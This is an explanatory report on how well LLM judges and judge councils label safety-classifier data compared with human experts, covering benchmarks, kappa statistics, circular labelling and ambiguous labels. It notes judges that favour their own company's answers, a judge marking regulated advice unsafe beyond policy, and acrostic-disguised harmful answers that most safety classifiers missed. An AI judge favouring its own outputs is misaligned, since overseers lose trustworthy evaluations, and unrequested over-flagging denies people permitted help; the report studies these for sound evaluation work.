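Judges can also flag too much. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compares LLM labels with human labels on 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments. Using its own judgment of what was toxic, Anthropic's Haiku model flagged 65% of the comments that people considered toxic and 19% of the others, for a kappa of 0.25. It flagged 22.3% of all comments, which implies that people labeled about 7.6% as toxic and that only about a fifth of Haiku's flags were correct. If a classifier matched every human label on 10,000 such comments, Haiku would wrongly reject about 2,000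 of its labels. Part of the gap may come from a lower threshold for toxicity, which a team could adjust with a golden set.

Civil Comments is also difficult for other models. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026), accuracy was consistently lower on it than on three other moderation datasets. The paper's validation study also found less agreement on a criterion that depends on the stance of the text's author, such as whether the author endorses a view.

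### Obvious harms and regulated advice

A team can measure how often its judges agree even without correct labels. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* tested six LLMs as judges of answers written by GPT-4o mini, using six yes/no criteria. One set of 300 requests concerned regulated advice and automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score or assessing a job applicant, and another 56 requests concerned violence and other obvious harms. The table gives the judges' raw agreement on the English answers, followed by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement.

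| Criterion | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and other obvious harms |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer safe? | 74% (−0.04) | 92% (0.60) |
| Does it refuse? | 99.8% (0.40) | 95% (0.90) |
| Does it include warnings? | 82% (0.13) | 81% (0.52) |
| Does it explain its decision? | 77% (0.54) | 77% (0.52) |

The judges agreed no more often than chance on whether regulated advice was safe. Much of the disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which marked most of these answers unsafe on the grounds that an LLM should not give such advice. The other five judges would usually outvote it. Whether Haiku was wrong depends on the policy the classifier is meant to enforce. If a company forbids its chatbot to give financial advice, Haiku may be the only judge applying the policy. The company can settle the question by writing down its policy and building a golden set that follows it, but not by adding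 judges.

The researchers also translated the answers into five languages and checked whether each judge kept its verdict. On the safety of regulated advice, GPT-4o mini was 100% consistent, apparently because it gave every answer the same verdict. Command-A was 98.7% consistent, but its alpha was 0.09 because it also gave nearly every answer the same verdict. Haiku was 80% consistent, but it used both verdicts often enough to reach an alpha of 0.58.

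The researchers read a sample of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts and found that it was better at detecting appropriate content than omissions. It marked one Hindi answer unsafe for lacking warnings but marked the English original safe, though it lacked them too. A golden set for a classifier that looks for missing disclaimers should therefore include many answers without disclaimers. More specific criteria may also help. In *PRBench* (2025), experts wrote the criteria for grading professional reasoning, and the better LLM judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

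### Checking each class separately

Many safety classifiers use more than two labels. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) sorted about 2.5 million chatbot responses into six classes, including "safe help" (giving limited or alternative help when full compliance would be unsafe) and "source isolation" (treating instructions inside quoted text as data). One small model, Llama-3.1-8B, judged each response three times, using three differently worded prompts. The three sets of verdicts agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.747. They were unanimous on 75% of responses, and nearly all the others went to a further panel of judges.

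One person then labelled 105 responses from three leading models without seeing the automated labels. The last column of the table covers the full dataset and shows, for each final label, how often all three prompts agreed.

| Class | Final label matched the human label | Three prompts unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 35 of 38 | 80% |
| Refusal | 18 of 21 | 62% |
| Clarification | 14 of 15 | 79% |
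| Safe help | 5 of 27 | 48% |
| Source isolation | 0 of 4 | 33% |
| All classes | 72 of 105 | 75% |

The overall match rate of 69% does not describe any of these classes well. If safe help made up only 5% of the data, and compliance, refusal and clarification made up the rest, the overall rate would be 87%, but four out of five cases of safe help would still be mislabelled.

Unanimity was lowest for the two classes with the worst match rates. A team can calculate unanimity on all its data without human labels, and use it to decide which classes need more golden items.

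The human labels had problems too. With some help from AI, Gupta and Tanwisuth reviewed the 22 responses that the human had labelled as safe help and the judges had labelled differently. By their account, the human's label fit the rubric in 12 cases. In one of these, the chatbot had declined to reproduce a long book excerpt and offered a summary instead. In another seven cases, the chatbot gave information without any visible limit, which is not enough to count as safe help. The last three were unclear without the user's request, which neither the judges nor the human had seen. All four "source isolation" labels seem to have been mistakes by the human. A golden set for such classes needs more than one rater and a rule for responses that fit two labels.

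*MUSE* (2026), a platform for testing the safety of multimodal models, found a similar difference in reliability between classes. Its judge agreed with human labels on 66% of 140 responses. The judge identified 94% of the responses that people labelled as compliance, but only 29 of its 50 "compliance" labels (58%) were correct. Its labels for direct refusals were much more reliable. Such a judge would often endorse a classifier that labelled partial compliance as full compliance.

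Two human raters also found the boundary of compliance difficult, with a kappa of 0.56, slightly below the 0.61 between the judge and humans. The 66% figure is not an estimate for ordinary traffic, because the researchers included extra examples of rare classes so they could check each class.

### When models make the reference labels

Some benchmarks use LLM judges to produce the reference labels against which they score classifiers. This becomes circular if the judges and a classifier make the same mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 unsafe responses and the judges label 200 of them safe. A classifier that misses the same 200 and another 100 has a true recall of 70%, but its measured recall will be 700 out of 800, or 87.5%. The benchmark will also count 200 false positives against a classifier that correctly flags all 1,000.

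Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, used models and experts to label 37,660 answers to risky Chinese questions as safe, unsafe or disputed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each labelled every answer. If all three agreed, their label was used. Otherwise, a fourth model, Opus 4.8, chose the label. Three human experts then independently checked a random share of the labels without seeing the models' verdicts: 20% where the three models agreed, 40% where they split two to one, and 80% where all three disagreed. An expert label always replaced the models' label.

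This design puts most of the experts' effort where the models disagree, but leaves 80% of the unanimous labels unchecked by experts. The experiments on shared mistakes showed that unanimous labels can also be wrong, and the random sample can be used to estimate how many are. If experts overturned 4% of the unanimous labels they checked, about 4% of the unchecked ones would probably be wrong too. That overturn rate is more useful for judging the benchmark than the number of experts or models.

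Yang and colleagues used the labels to score seven safety classifiers on answers to disguised questions. YuFeng-XGuard caught the most unsafe answers, 64%, and flagged 12% of the safe ones. WildGuard flagged 3% of the safe answers but caught only 23% of the unsafe ones. All seven did badly on acrostics, where the first letters of the lines spell out a hidden message. In one type of acrostic, 976 of the 1,076 answers had reference labels of unsafe, and no classifier caught more than 26% of these.

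The acrostic results suggest that the benchmark is not purely circular, because the classifiers would have scored higher if they had shared a blind spot with the judges. But the labelling process also drew on an internal policy that the classifiers had not been given. That policy counts a faithful translation of a sentence praising smoking as unsafe unless the chatbot adds criticism or context. YuFeng-XGuard called such a translation safe, which would be correct under many other policies. Some of the classifiers' apparent errors may therefore come from applying different rules.

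Researchers can also use agreement among the judges in place of a human check. For *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026), five LLMs sorted 3,133 prompts into requests for malicious code and requests for security knowledge. The paper bases its claim of validation on the judges' agreement, reporting that they were unanimous on 69.3% of prompts and had a kappa of 0.876. These two figures are incompatible if all five judges labelled every prompt. Even if the judges had split four to one on every other prompt, kappa could not exceed 0.75. Missing votes might explain the difference. The paper also reports that no prompt was too ambiguous to label, but five yes/no votes always produce a majority. Neither result shows whether a person would have chosen the same labels.

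A council built to find labelling errors was circular in another way. You and Paul (2025), in *Adjudicator*, describe a system from Google's Trust & Safety team in which three LLM agents vote on whether an existing label is wrong. You and Paul could not publish results on internal data, so they tested it on 1,000 product listings from a public e-commerce dataset. The dataset supplied the human check, because it identified 500 of the category labels as human errors and 500 as correct. The results were:

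| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single LLM | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Council without the category graph | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Council with the category graph | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

F1 combines precision and recall in one score. The 0.99 does not show that the council can find errors, because one agent received information taken from the correct label. The program gave this agent the distance between the assigned category and the correct category in the shop's category tree, and told it to report an error whenever the distance was above zero. That agent's vote could override the other two. In real use, nobody knows the correct category in advance. The council found only three of the 15 errors for which the distance was zero and therefore no help.

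The fair comparison is between the first two rows. The council without the hint found 225 of the 500 errors and wrongly flagged about 40 correct labels. The single LLM found 190 errors and wrongly flagged 98 correct labels. The council took four times as long. About 15% of labels in the full dataset are wrong, a much lower share than in the test. At that rate, roughly half of the council's flags would be false alarms, compared with three quarters of the single LLM's.

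In You and Paul's first attempt, the agents had neutral prompts and found no errors, which You and Paul attribute to LLMs' tendency to agree with the label they are shown. The agents began to find errors only after You and Paul told them to be strict and not to give a label the benefit of the doubt. A team that shows its judges the classifier's labels should therefore include some labels it knows are wrong, to check that the judges can reject a label.

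### Validating the final label

Many systems pass an item through several judging steps, and the final label can often be wrong even when each step looks acceptable. For example, if a label requires a yes from two judges, and each yes is right 80% of the time independently of the other, both are right only 64% of the time.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) measured this problem in their own work, *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*. They had developed a method for getting a model to describe hidden behaviour it picked up in training, and compared it with an earlier method. One LLM judge decided whether a description matched the hidden behaviour. If it matched, another judge decided whether the description was "broad", meaning that it named a general tendency such as giving false information, or merely repeated training examples. If it didn't match, further judging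 steps identified what had gone wrong, for example whether the model had made up a behaviour.

Four people and two AI models rated samples of the final labels without seeing the judges' verdicts. The judges agreed with the majority of these raters with a kappa of 0.53 on whether a description matched, 0.38 on whether an incorrect description was made up, and 0.15 on whether a correct one was broad. According to the human ratings, only 36% of the "broad" labels were right. Some of these errors came from the previous step, since the human raters found that more than a third of the descriptions in this sample did not report the hidden behaviour at all.

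The corrections changed some results more than others. For a model trained to give false answers, the judges had counted 420 broad descriptions out of 500, and the raters' verdicts reduced this to between 110 and 150. For a model trained on former German city names, the judges had counted 37 broad descriptions from the earlier method and 13 from the new one. After correction, the new method led by about 11 to 4. The new method still produced fewer made-up behaviours, but the earlier method's rate was now about 1.7 times the new method's rate instead of twice. These corrections rest on small samples and on raters who often disagreed, so the direction of each change is more reliable than its size.

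A majority vote also needs checking. In Gao's data, the majority vote of three LLMs caught at most 23% of harmful responses, although one of them alone caught 65%. A team could measure each LLM's recall correctly and still not expect this. The golden set should therefore test the exact label that the team will use, after any voting, tie-breaking and review by further judges.

### Councils in production

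First-hand accounts from companies are rarer than benchmark studies. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes how one team builds automated judges from a golden set. The team measures agreement between judge and experts with Krippendorff's alpha, which it also uses for agreement among human raters, so the two can be compared directly. It then uses AI to help revise the standards with the lowest agreement. After each revision, a person reads the record of how the judge reached its verdicts before interpreting the new score. The team stops when agreement no longer improves or reaches the level among human raters. The final score is likely to be too high because the team uses the same golden set to revise the standards and to score the judge.

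*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that estimates how much content breaks a platform's rules. An LLM receives the images or video frames, the text and an expert-reviewed description of the policy, and returns a label with a short reason. Before the platform uses a new measure, the LLM and its prompt must meet a minimum standard on items labelled by policy experts. The platform also compares the LLM's estimates with those from a majority vote of three human reviewers, and sets limits for each policy on how far the two may differ. Bias matters because violations are rare. If 0.5% of content breaks a rule, an LLM that wrongly flags 0.5% of everything else will roughly double the estimate.

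In internal tests, the LLM's accuracy was within about 3.2% of the human reviewers' accuracy, and its F1 score was within about 0.5% of theirs. These are relative differences, so if the reviewers were right 90% of the time, a gap of 3.2% could mean the LLM was right 87% of the time and made almost 30% more mistakes than they did.

The platform also tested a majority vote of three LLMs in two policy areas. The vote found more violations and raised fewer false alarms than a typical single model, and it closed most of the gap between such a model and a single human reviewer. The best single model would have been a stricter baseline. After launch, the platform repeats its checks on new expert-labelled items, because the policy, the content and the LLM can all change.

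## Comparisons with human experts

Researchers often test whether LLM judges agree with experts as often as the experts agree with each other. If two clinicians give the same verdict on 80% of answers, a council that matches a clinician on 80% seems good enough to stand in for one. Some councils have met this standard and others have fallen well short. Part of the difference comes from the questions, because experts disagree more when the criteria are vague.

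### Two medical panels that matched the experts

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout et al., 2026) tested how 25 models reply to people in a suicide or self-harm crisis. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote 718 conversations. For each one, they edited an LLM's draft into a list of yes/no criteria, such as whether the reply gives the number of a crisis line. Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged every reply against these criteria by majority vote.

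To validate this panel, three clinicians independently labelled replies to 75 of the conversations, making 2,908 judgments in all. Kappa averaged 0.64 between two clinicians and 0.73 between the panel and a single clinician, and it was 0.82 between the panel and the clinicians' majority. The panel also came close to the clinicians on one of the study's main results. Among replies that recognised the crisis, the clinicians judged that 38.0% left out at least one step toward getting help, compared with 38.6% for the panel.

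Rein and colleagues do not conclude that the panel is more expert than the clinicians. The panel has an advantage in this comparison because a majority vote of three cancels some of the random errors in a single clinician's labels. If both labels were equally common and each clinician were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, two clinicians would have a kappa of 0.64, as in the study. A majority vote of three more clinicians would have a kappa of 0.76 with a single clinician, and a judge that was never wrong would have only 0.80. Under these assumptions, the panel's 0.73 is slightly below the kappa for three more clinicians.

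*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* compared its LLM jury with a second human panel. First, panels of two specialists read the records of hospital patients, agreed on a diagnosis for each, and scored one LLM's diagnosis from 1 to 5 on criteria including accuracy, reasoning and safety. A different panel then re-scored 30 of the LLM's diagnoses. The jury's scores were closer than the second panel's to the original scores.

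The second panel and the jury both had the first panel's diagnosis and the LLM's output, but not the patient's record. That makes the comparison between them fair, but two panels that both knew the case would probably have agreed more closely. The researchers had also calibrated the jury, which was initially about a point stricter than the specialists, by fitting its scores to theirs. This favours the jury because it adjusts its scores to match the first panels' scoring habits.

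### Judges more lenient than clinicians

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) found much weaker agreement. Afrasyab, a physician, took 50 medical conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A safe answer would then usually point out or ask about the missing information. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google answered, then judged all 200 answers.

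Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab then labelled 50 of the answers without knowing which model had written them or what the judges had decided. The stricter clinician called 52% of the answers appropriate, the other 70%, and Afrasyab 54%. The table compares the two independent clinicians with the judges and with three ways of pooling the judges' votes.

| Judge or rule | Answers called appropriate | Kappa with stricter clinician | Kappa with other clinician |
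|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| At least two of the four | 82% | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| At least three of the four | 70% | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| All four | 62% | 0.56 | 0.38 |

All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. Measured against that clinician's labels, GPT-5.5 accepted 25 of the 26 appropriate answers, but also 17 of the 24 inappropriate ones. Requiring all four judges to accept an answer reduced the wrong acceptances to 8. Grok alone wrongly accepted 9, and it accepted one more appropriate answer than the unanimous council did. Pooling the judges therefore gained almost nothing over using the best one, although a team would have needed expert labels to identify it.

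The four judges unanimously accepted 31 answers. The stricter clinician agreed with 74% of these verdicts and the more lenient one with 84%. Even by the more lenient one's judgment, 16% of the unanimous acceptances were wrong, compared with 9.1% of the unanimous verdicts in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

The sample is small, with 50 answers from only 33 conversations, and the 95% confidence interval for the unanimous council's kappa with the stricter clinician runs from 0.27 to 0.79. Compared with the second clinician, only GPT-5.5 was clearly too lenient. The automatic deletion also did not always work as intended. Afrasyab reviewed the 33 shortened conversations and judged that 14 could still be answered and that 7 asked for rewriting or administrative help, where a warning about missing facts makes little sense.

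However, these flawed items don't seem to explain the leniency. On the 28 answers to clinical questions that really lacked necessary information, the judges' acceptance rate exceeded the human majority's by 29 percentage points, compared with 21 points on all 50 answers. Across all 200 answers, the judges were unanimous on 88% of those where the question lacked necessary information and on 65% of those where it could still be answered. They agreed most on the kind of question where they were most lenient, and a vote among judges can't correct a leniency that they all share.

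Other judges are too strict, as the hospital jury was before calibration, and changing the prompt can greatly change a judge's strictness. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), models assessed whether research proposals were sound, and experts supplied the correct labels. With a standard prompt, Llama-3.3-70B recognised every sound proposal but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With the paper's "aggressive" prompt, it recognised 55.6% of the unsound proposals and 74.4% of the sound ones. The gap between its sensitivity and its false-acceptance rate grew from 5 percentage points to 30. The new prompt therefore made the judge's verdicts more informative, as well as making it reject more often.

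Leniency does less harm when a team only wants to rank systems. Rein and colleagues rescored all 25 models with a panel of three different judges. Scores were 4.5 percentage points lower on average, but the ranking barely changed, and no model moved more than two places. Rankings of classifiers could be similarly stable if the judges are about equally lenient toward each one. But a 4.5-point shift in a single classifier's measured error rate could determine whether it passes or fails.

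### When the judge and the system share a provider

Judges can be unequally lenient by favouring answers from their own companies' models. In Afrasyab's test, GPT-5.5 rated 86% of its own answers appropriate, while the other three judges accepted an average of 70% of them. GPT-5.5 was also about 5 points more lenient than the other judges toward other models' answers, and roughly 11 points of the 16-point gap remain after subtracting this general leniency.

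After the same adjustment, Gemini favoured its own answers by 11 points and Grok by 4, while Claude was 2 points harder on its own. Afrasyab tested the overall pattern by comparing all 24 ways of pairing the four judges with the four models as their "own". The real pairing produced the strongest effect, which gives a p-value of 1/24, or about 0.04. For GPT-5.5 alone, the effect was not statistically significant. Because the experiment included only one model per company, the results also don't show whether a judge favours its company's models, its own answers in particular, or a familiar style.

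When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it rated 14% of its own answers as overconfident, which placed it second among the four models. The other three judges rated 30% of its answers as overconfident, which placed it third. A council with judges from several companies protects against this bias, because each judge has only one vote on its own company's answers. Dropping any single judge from the panel of four left the ranking of the models unchanged.

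It is unclear how much of this carries over to classifiers. A judge might recognise the style of an answer several paragraphs long, but a label such as "toxic" is too short to have one. The judge might still favour a related model if it sees an LLM classifier's written reasons. If it sees only the label, false agreement is more likely to come from mistakes that the judge and classifier share.

### An exam question with two readings

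Clinicians who disagree may have made mistakes, but experts can also interpret the same rule differently. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) had three qualified examiners and 26 LLMs grade the same 15 essays from a mock Thai bar exam, using the same question, model answer and official grading rules. The examiners' agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.36, compared with 0.77 for a panel of three leading LLMs.

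The whole difference came from one of the three questions. On the ten essays that answered the other two, the examiners and the three LLMs agreed equally well, with an alpha of 0.75. The remaining question asked when a company is bound by a director's acts. Some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the legal provision that protects outsiders who act in good faith. The official rules award 0 or 1 point out of 10 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but don't specify how serious a missing citation is. Two examiners gave such essays between 6 and 8 points, and the third gave them 1 or 2. The examiners' alpha for the five essays on this question was −0.34, meaning they agreed less than chance would predict.

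Akarajaradwong and colleagues averaged each LLM's scores for the three essays with the missing citation. Of the 26 models, 22 scored in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and 3 scored between them and the strict examiner. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.33, came close to the strict examiner. Its scores correlated with that examiner's at just 0.22 over all 15 essays, so it was probably grading erratically rather than applying the same standard.

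A council of these models would have been nearly unanimous about essays on which qualified examiners disagree by four points or more. The usual way of choosing judges, which is to select the LLM that agrees best with the examiners' average, makes this unanimity more likely. The two lenient examiners dominate that average, so a judge that graded strictly would match it poorly and be excluded.

The evidence comes from three essays and three examiners. A two-to-one split is weak evidence of which reading most Thai examiners would take, and the strict reading could be the more common one. The LLMs' agreement can't show which is more common, because the grading rules they all received don't contain the answer.

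### Choosing between research proposals

Matching experts is harder still when the criterion is as broad as the quality of an idea. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. An LLM wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Each researcher worked alone, then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised the scores.

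The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals. The golden label for each pair is the preference of one researcher who was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Scores from researchers outside that discussion favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time. The other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better than chance, within the margin of error, although those two are among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

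The tests used single models, but these results suggest a council would gain little, since a majority vote improves on its members only if they do better than chance. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. The human figure is also approximate, and agreement rose to 83% when Baig and colleagues counted only the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals.

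Each proposal answered a question about a research problem. The instructions told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well it did so, but Baig and colleagues found from the models' written reasons that the models often did. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which both answered the same question. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. A council given the same prompt would probably have shared this systematic error.

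The experts' preferences may be a weak standard too. Before the discussions, the experts had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

### Why the results differ

The tasks in these studies range from spotting a telephone number in a reply to judging whether a research plan is promising. DistressBench has both concrete and vague criteria, so it shows the effect of wording within one study. The table gives the share of criteria that replies met, how often two clinicians gave the same verdict, and the kappas.

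| What the criterion concerns | Share met | Clinicians agree | Kappa, clinicians | Kappa, panel with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives disclaimers | 5% | 92.8% | 0.274 | 0.554 |
| Offers crisis resources | 64% | 89.5% | 0.771 | 0.845 |
| Avoids moralising | 90% | 85.9% | 0.206 | 0.282 |
| Avoids harmful content | 85% | 84.4% | 0.387 | 0.525 |
| Calms the situation | 45% | 80.9% | 0.614 | 0.673 |
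| Shows compassion | 75% | 79.7% | 0.457 | 0.575 |
| Recognises the distress | 75% | 75.1% | 0.332 | 0.488 |

Clinicians agreed most on whether a reply contained a disclaimer or a crisis resource, which they could check by looking for particular content. They agreed least on whether it recognised the user's distress. Agreement was slightly lower when the user stated the distress openly, although Rein and colleagues had first suspected that subtle distress caused the disagreement. Agreement was no higher on criteria that quoted the user's own words.

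The clinicians probably disagreed because the guidelines were incomplete. For one criterion, they judged whether the reply identified a possible suicide attempt. Some may have required the reply to say so, while others accepted one that acted on the danger without naming it. A team classifying toxic comments faces the same problem when its definition covers "disrespectful" comments. Deciding whether sarcasm counts, for instance, should improve agreement among both experts and LLM judges.

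Disagreement among LLM judges can help find such gaps. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), five judges graded medical reasoning, and the criteria they disagreed on most were ones that an independent expert review had flagged as under-specified. The researchers sent these criteria back to experts for revision. This method can miss a gap when the judges all fill it in the same way, as nearly all the LLMs did with the grading rules for the Thai exam.

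Rare classes lower kappa, which explains the clinicians' kappa of 0.274 on disclaimers despite their 92.8% agreement. Mixing criteria with very different rates raises the overall kappa. A rater who never read the replies, but knew that they seldom contain disclaimers and seldom moralise, would score zero on each type of criterion and above zero on all the criteria together. When Rein and colleagues averaged the kappas for the seven types, the panel still scored higher, but its figure fell from 0.73 to 0.56 and the clinicians' fell from 0.64 to 0.43.

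Selection also raised the panel's agreement with the clinicians, but only slightly. Rein and colleagues tried all 455 possible panels of three from a pool of 15 models and kept the one that agreed best with the clinicians. To estimate how much luck contributed, they repeated the selection 75 times, each time leaving out one conversation and testing the winning panel on it. Kappa fell only from 0.732 to 0.726. The panel that ranked 308th still reached 0.718, so most of the panels would have beaten the clinicians' 0.64.

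This check used new conversations but the same three clinicians, so it doesn't show how well the panel would agree with other clinicians. Afrasyab's results suggest that the choice of clinician matters, because Gemini had the second-highest agreement with the stricter clinician and the lowest with the other.

### When several labels are defensible

The methods in earlier sections assume that the golden label is correct, which Guerdan and colleagues question. They call a rating task indeterminate when some items have more than one reasonable label, for example because the definition is ambiguous or because people from different cultures interpret the same comment differently. Most golden sets don't show this, because raters have to choose a single label and a majority vote then removes any disagreement between them.

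*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this "forced choice" with a "response set", in which the rater ticks every label that seems reasonable. The two methods can favour different judges. Suppose that 140 of 200 golden comments have one defensible label, and that "toxic" and "not toxic" are both defensible for the other 60. Forced to choose, the experts give the commenters the benefit of the doubt and label all 60 "not toxic". Judge A is nearly always right on the clear comments but labels 45 of the ambiguous ones "toxic". Judge B makes more mistakes on the clear comments but, like the experts, tends to label the ambiguous ones "not toxic", so it can score higher under forced choice.

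| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 140 clear comments | 138 | 120 |
| Same choice as the experts on the 60 ambiguous comments | 15 | 60 |
| Accuracy by forced choice | 76.5% | 90% |
| Share of labels that the experts find reasonable | 99% | 90% |

Forced choice makes Judge B look much better than Judge A, although Judge B is wrong on 20 clear comments and Judge A on only 2. It would distort a test of the classifier in the same way, by counting defensible labels as errors.

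Guerdan and colleagues trace the variation in human labels to three sources: real differences in how people read an item, slips of attention, and the way people choose when they find several labels reasonable. They express this as a product:

O = F × E × θ*

Here θ* gives the share of raters who, after careful thought, would accept each set of labels. E describes how slips change those sets, F describes how raters pick one label from a set, and O is the distribution of single labels that the team sees.

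Suppose that 30% of raters consider a comment clearly toxic, 30% consider it clearly not toxic, 40% find both labels reasonable, and nobody picks a label by mistake. If the undecided raters choose "toxic" a quarter of the time, 40% of all raters choose it (0.30 + 0.40 × 0.25), and the golden label is "not toxic". If they choose it three quarters of the time, the share rises to 60% and the golden label becomes "toxic", even though nobody's opinion of the comment has changed.

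A team can't infer the raters' underlying opinions from the single labels. A 40% vote for "toxic" could come from the mixture just described, or from 40% of raters who are certain the comment is toxic and 60% who are certain it isn't. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices identify the underlying opinions only if the task offers a separate option for every possible set of reasonable labels. With two labels, a team can do this by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to choose it whenever both labels seem reasonable.

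One study tested five commercial LLMs as judges of toxicity on the Civil Comments data. The judge that common validation methods selected performed 34% worse than the one the study's own framework selected. This comparison assumes, among other things, that all raters make accidental errors at the same rate and choose between acceptable labels in the same way. Real raters probably differ in both respects.

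Even with response sets, a site's owners have to decide how to treat ambiguous comments. In the example with 30%, 30% and 40%, 70% of raters find "toxic" reasonable but only 30% consider it the sole reasonable label. A site for children might hide every comment that most people could reasonably call toxic, including this one. A political forum might keep it because it hides only comments that most people consider clearly toxic. Judge A's "toxic" labels on ambiguous comments may then be right for the children's site and wrong for the forum. A team that already has a firm rule for unclear cases can write it into the guidelines and ask for single labels.

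Ambiguity also affects the correction formula and prediction-powered inference, because both rely on the golden labels. If the experts label every unclear comment "not toxic", the corrected accuracy measures how well the classifier matches that practice. In Afrasyab's data, the choice of expert changed the council's results. With the stricter clinician as the standard, 26 answers (52%) were appropriate, and the unanimous council accepted 23 of them (88%). With the other clinician, 35 answers (70%) were appropriate, and the same council accepted 26 of them (74%).

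### What agreement between experts can establish

A judge can agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other. In the example of clinicians who are right 90% of the time, two clinicians had a kappa of 0.64 with each other, but a perfect judge would have had a kappa of 0.80 with either of them. A council that exceeds the agreement between experts may therefore still make many mistakes that better judges would avoid.

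Agreement among experts isn't a minimum standard either, because when it is low, it is easy to beat. The DistressBench panel comfortably exceeded the clinicians' kappa on disclaimers and narrowly exceeded it on moralising, where the panel's kappa was only 0.28. Rein and colleagues also asked clinicians to rate the safety of each turn in a conversation, and kappa among them was about 0.03, which almost any judge could have matched. The researchers were right to withdraw the measure, because labels on which experts barely agree can't be used for validation.

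Agreement among experts also depends on how researchers collect and filter the labels. In TASTE, before discussion, the preferences of all the researchers matched their colleagues' 53% of the time, about the same as guessing. After discussion, strong-confidence preferences matched 68% of the time, and preferences on the pairs in the final benchmark matched 77% of the time. Some of the early disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Discussion can fix a misreading, so it helps to let experts confer after they have labelled alone. But a classifier in use also has to handle the unclear items that this filtering removes, and a council's results on clear items may not hold for unclear ones.

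Experts are sometimes wrong. In the hospital study, the most senior specialists reviewed 20 cases on which the LLMs and the first panels disagreed most, and they saw both diagnoses. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* reports that their verdicts favoured the LLMs' combined diagnoses. Because the researchers chose these cases for extreme disagreement, the result doesn't show how often the panels were wrong overall. It does suggest that a second expert should review golden items on which the council and the first expert differ.

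Sending only the disagreements to a second expert introduces its own bias. The second expert can find cases where the council was right and the first expert wrong, but not cases where both made the same mistake, so the review can raise the council's measured accuracy but hardly ever lower it. The second expert should also review a random sample of the items on which the council and the first expert agreed.

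A fairer comparison treats the council as one more expert. With three experts, a team can set one aside and measure how often that expert and the council each match the other two on the same items. Repeating this for each expert shows whether the council could replace one of them without reducing agreement. The team should also compare acceptance rates, because a council and an expert can have similar agreement but a different balance of false acceptances and false rejections. GPT-5.5's kappa with Afrasyab's second clinician was 0.40, not far below the 0.47 between the two clinicians, but the model called 84% of the answers appropriate, a higher share than either clinician did.

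## How reinforcement learning from AI feedback uses the same judges

An LLM judge can help train a model as well as test one. In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, receives a number called a reward, and changes to get higher rewards. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) applies this method to an LLM and bases the rewards on an AI judge's verdicts. Researchers call the LLM being trained the policy.

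### From answers to rewards

RLAIF has four steps:

1. The policy writes one or more answers to a prompt, such as a user's question.
2. An AI judge reads the prompt, the answers and a written principle, such as "prefer the less harmful answer", and compares or scores the answers.
3. The verdicts become rewards, either directly or through another model that learns to imitate them.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers with high rewards become more likely and answers with low rewards become less likely.

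A judge's verdict can show how strongly it prefers an answer. An LLM assigns a probability to each possible next word, so a program can prompt the judge to answer "1" or "2" and read the probability of each. Many judges favour an answer because of its position, so Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, prompted the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and averaged the results. If the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.8 in one order and 0.6 in the other, the label is 0.7.

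The model that imitates the judge is called a reward model. It gives each answer a score r, and its training adjusts the scores until they predict the judge's preferences:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A label of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of 0.85 between the two scores. The reward model can then score new answers with little compute and without the judge. However, it usually learns from answers the policy generated before training, so its scores become less reliable as the policy changes.

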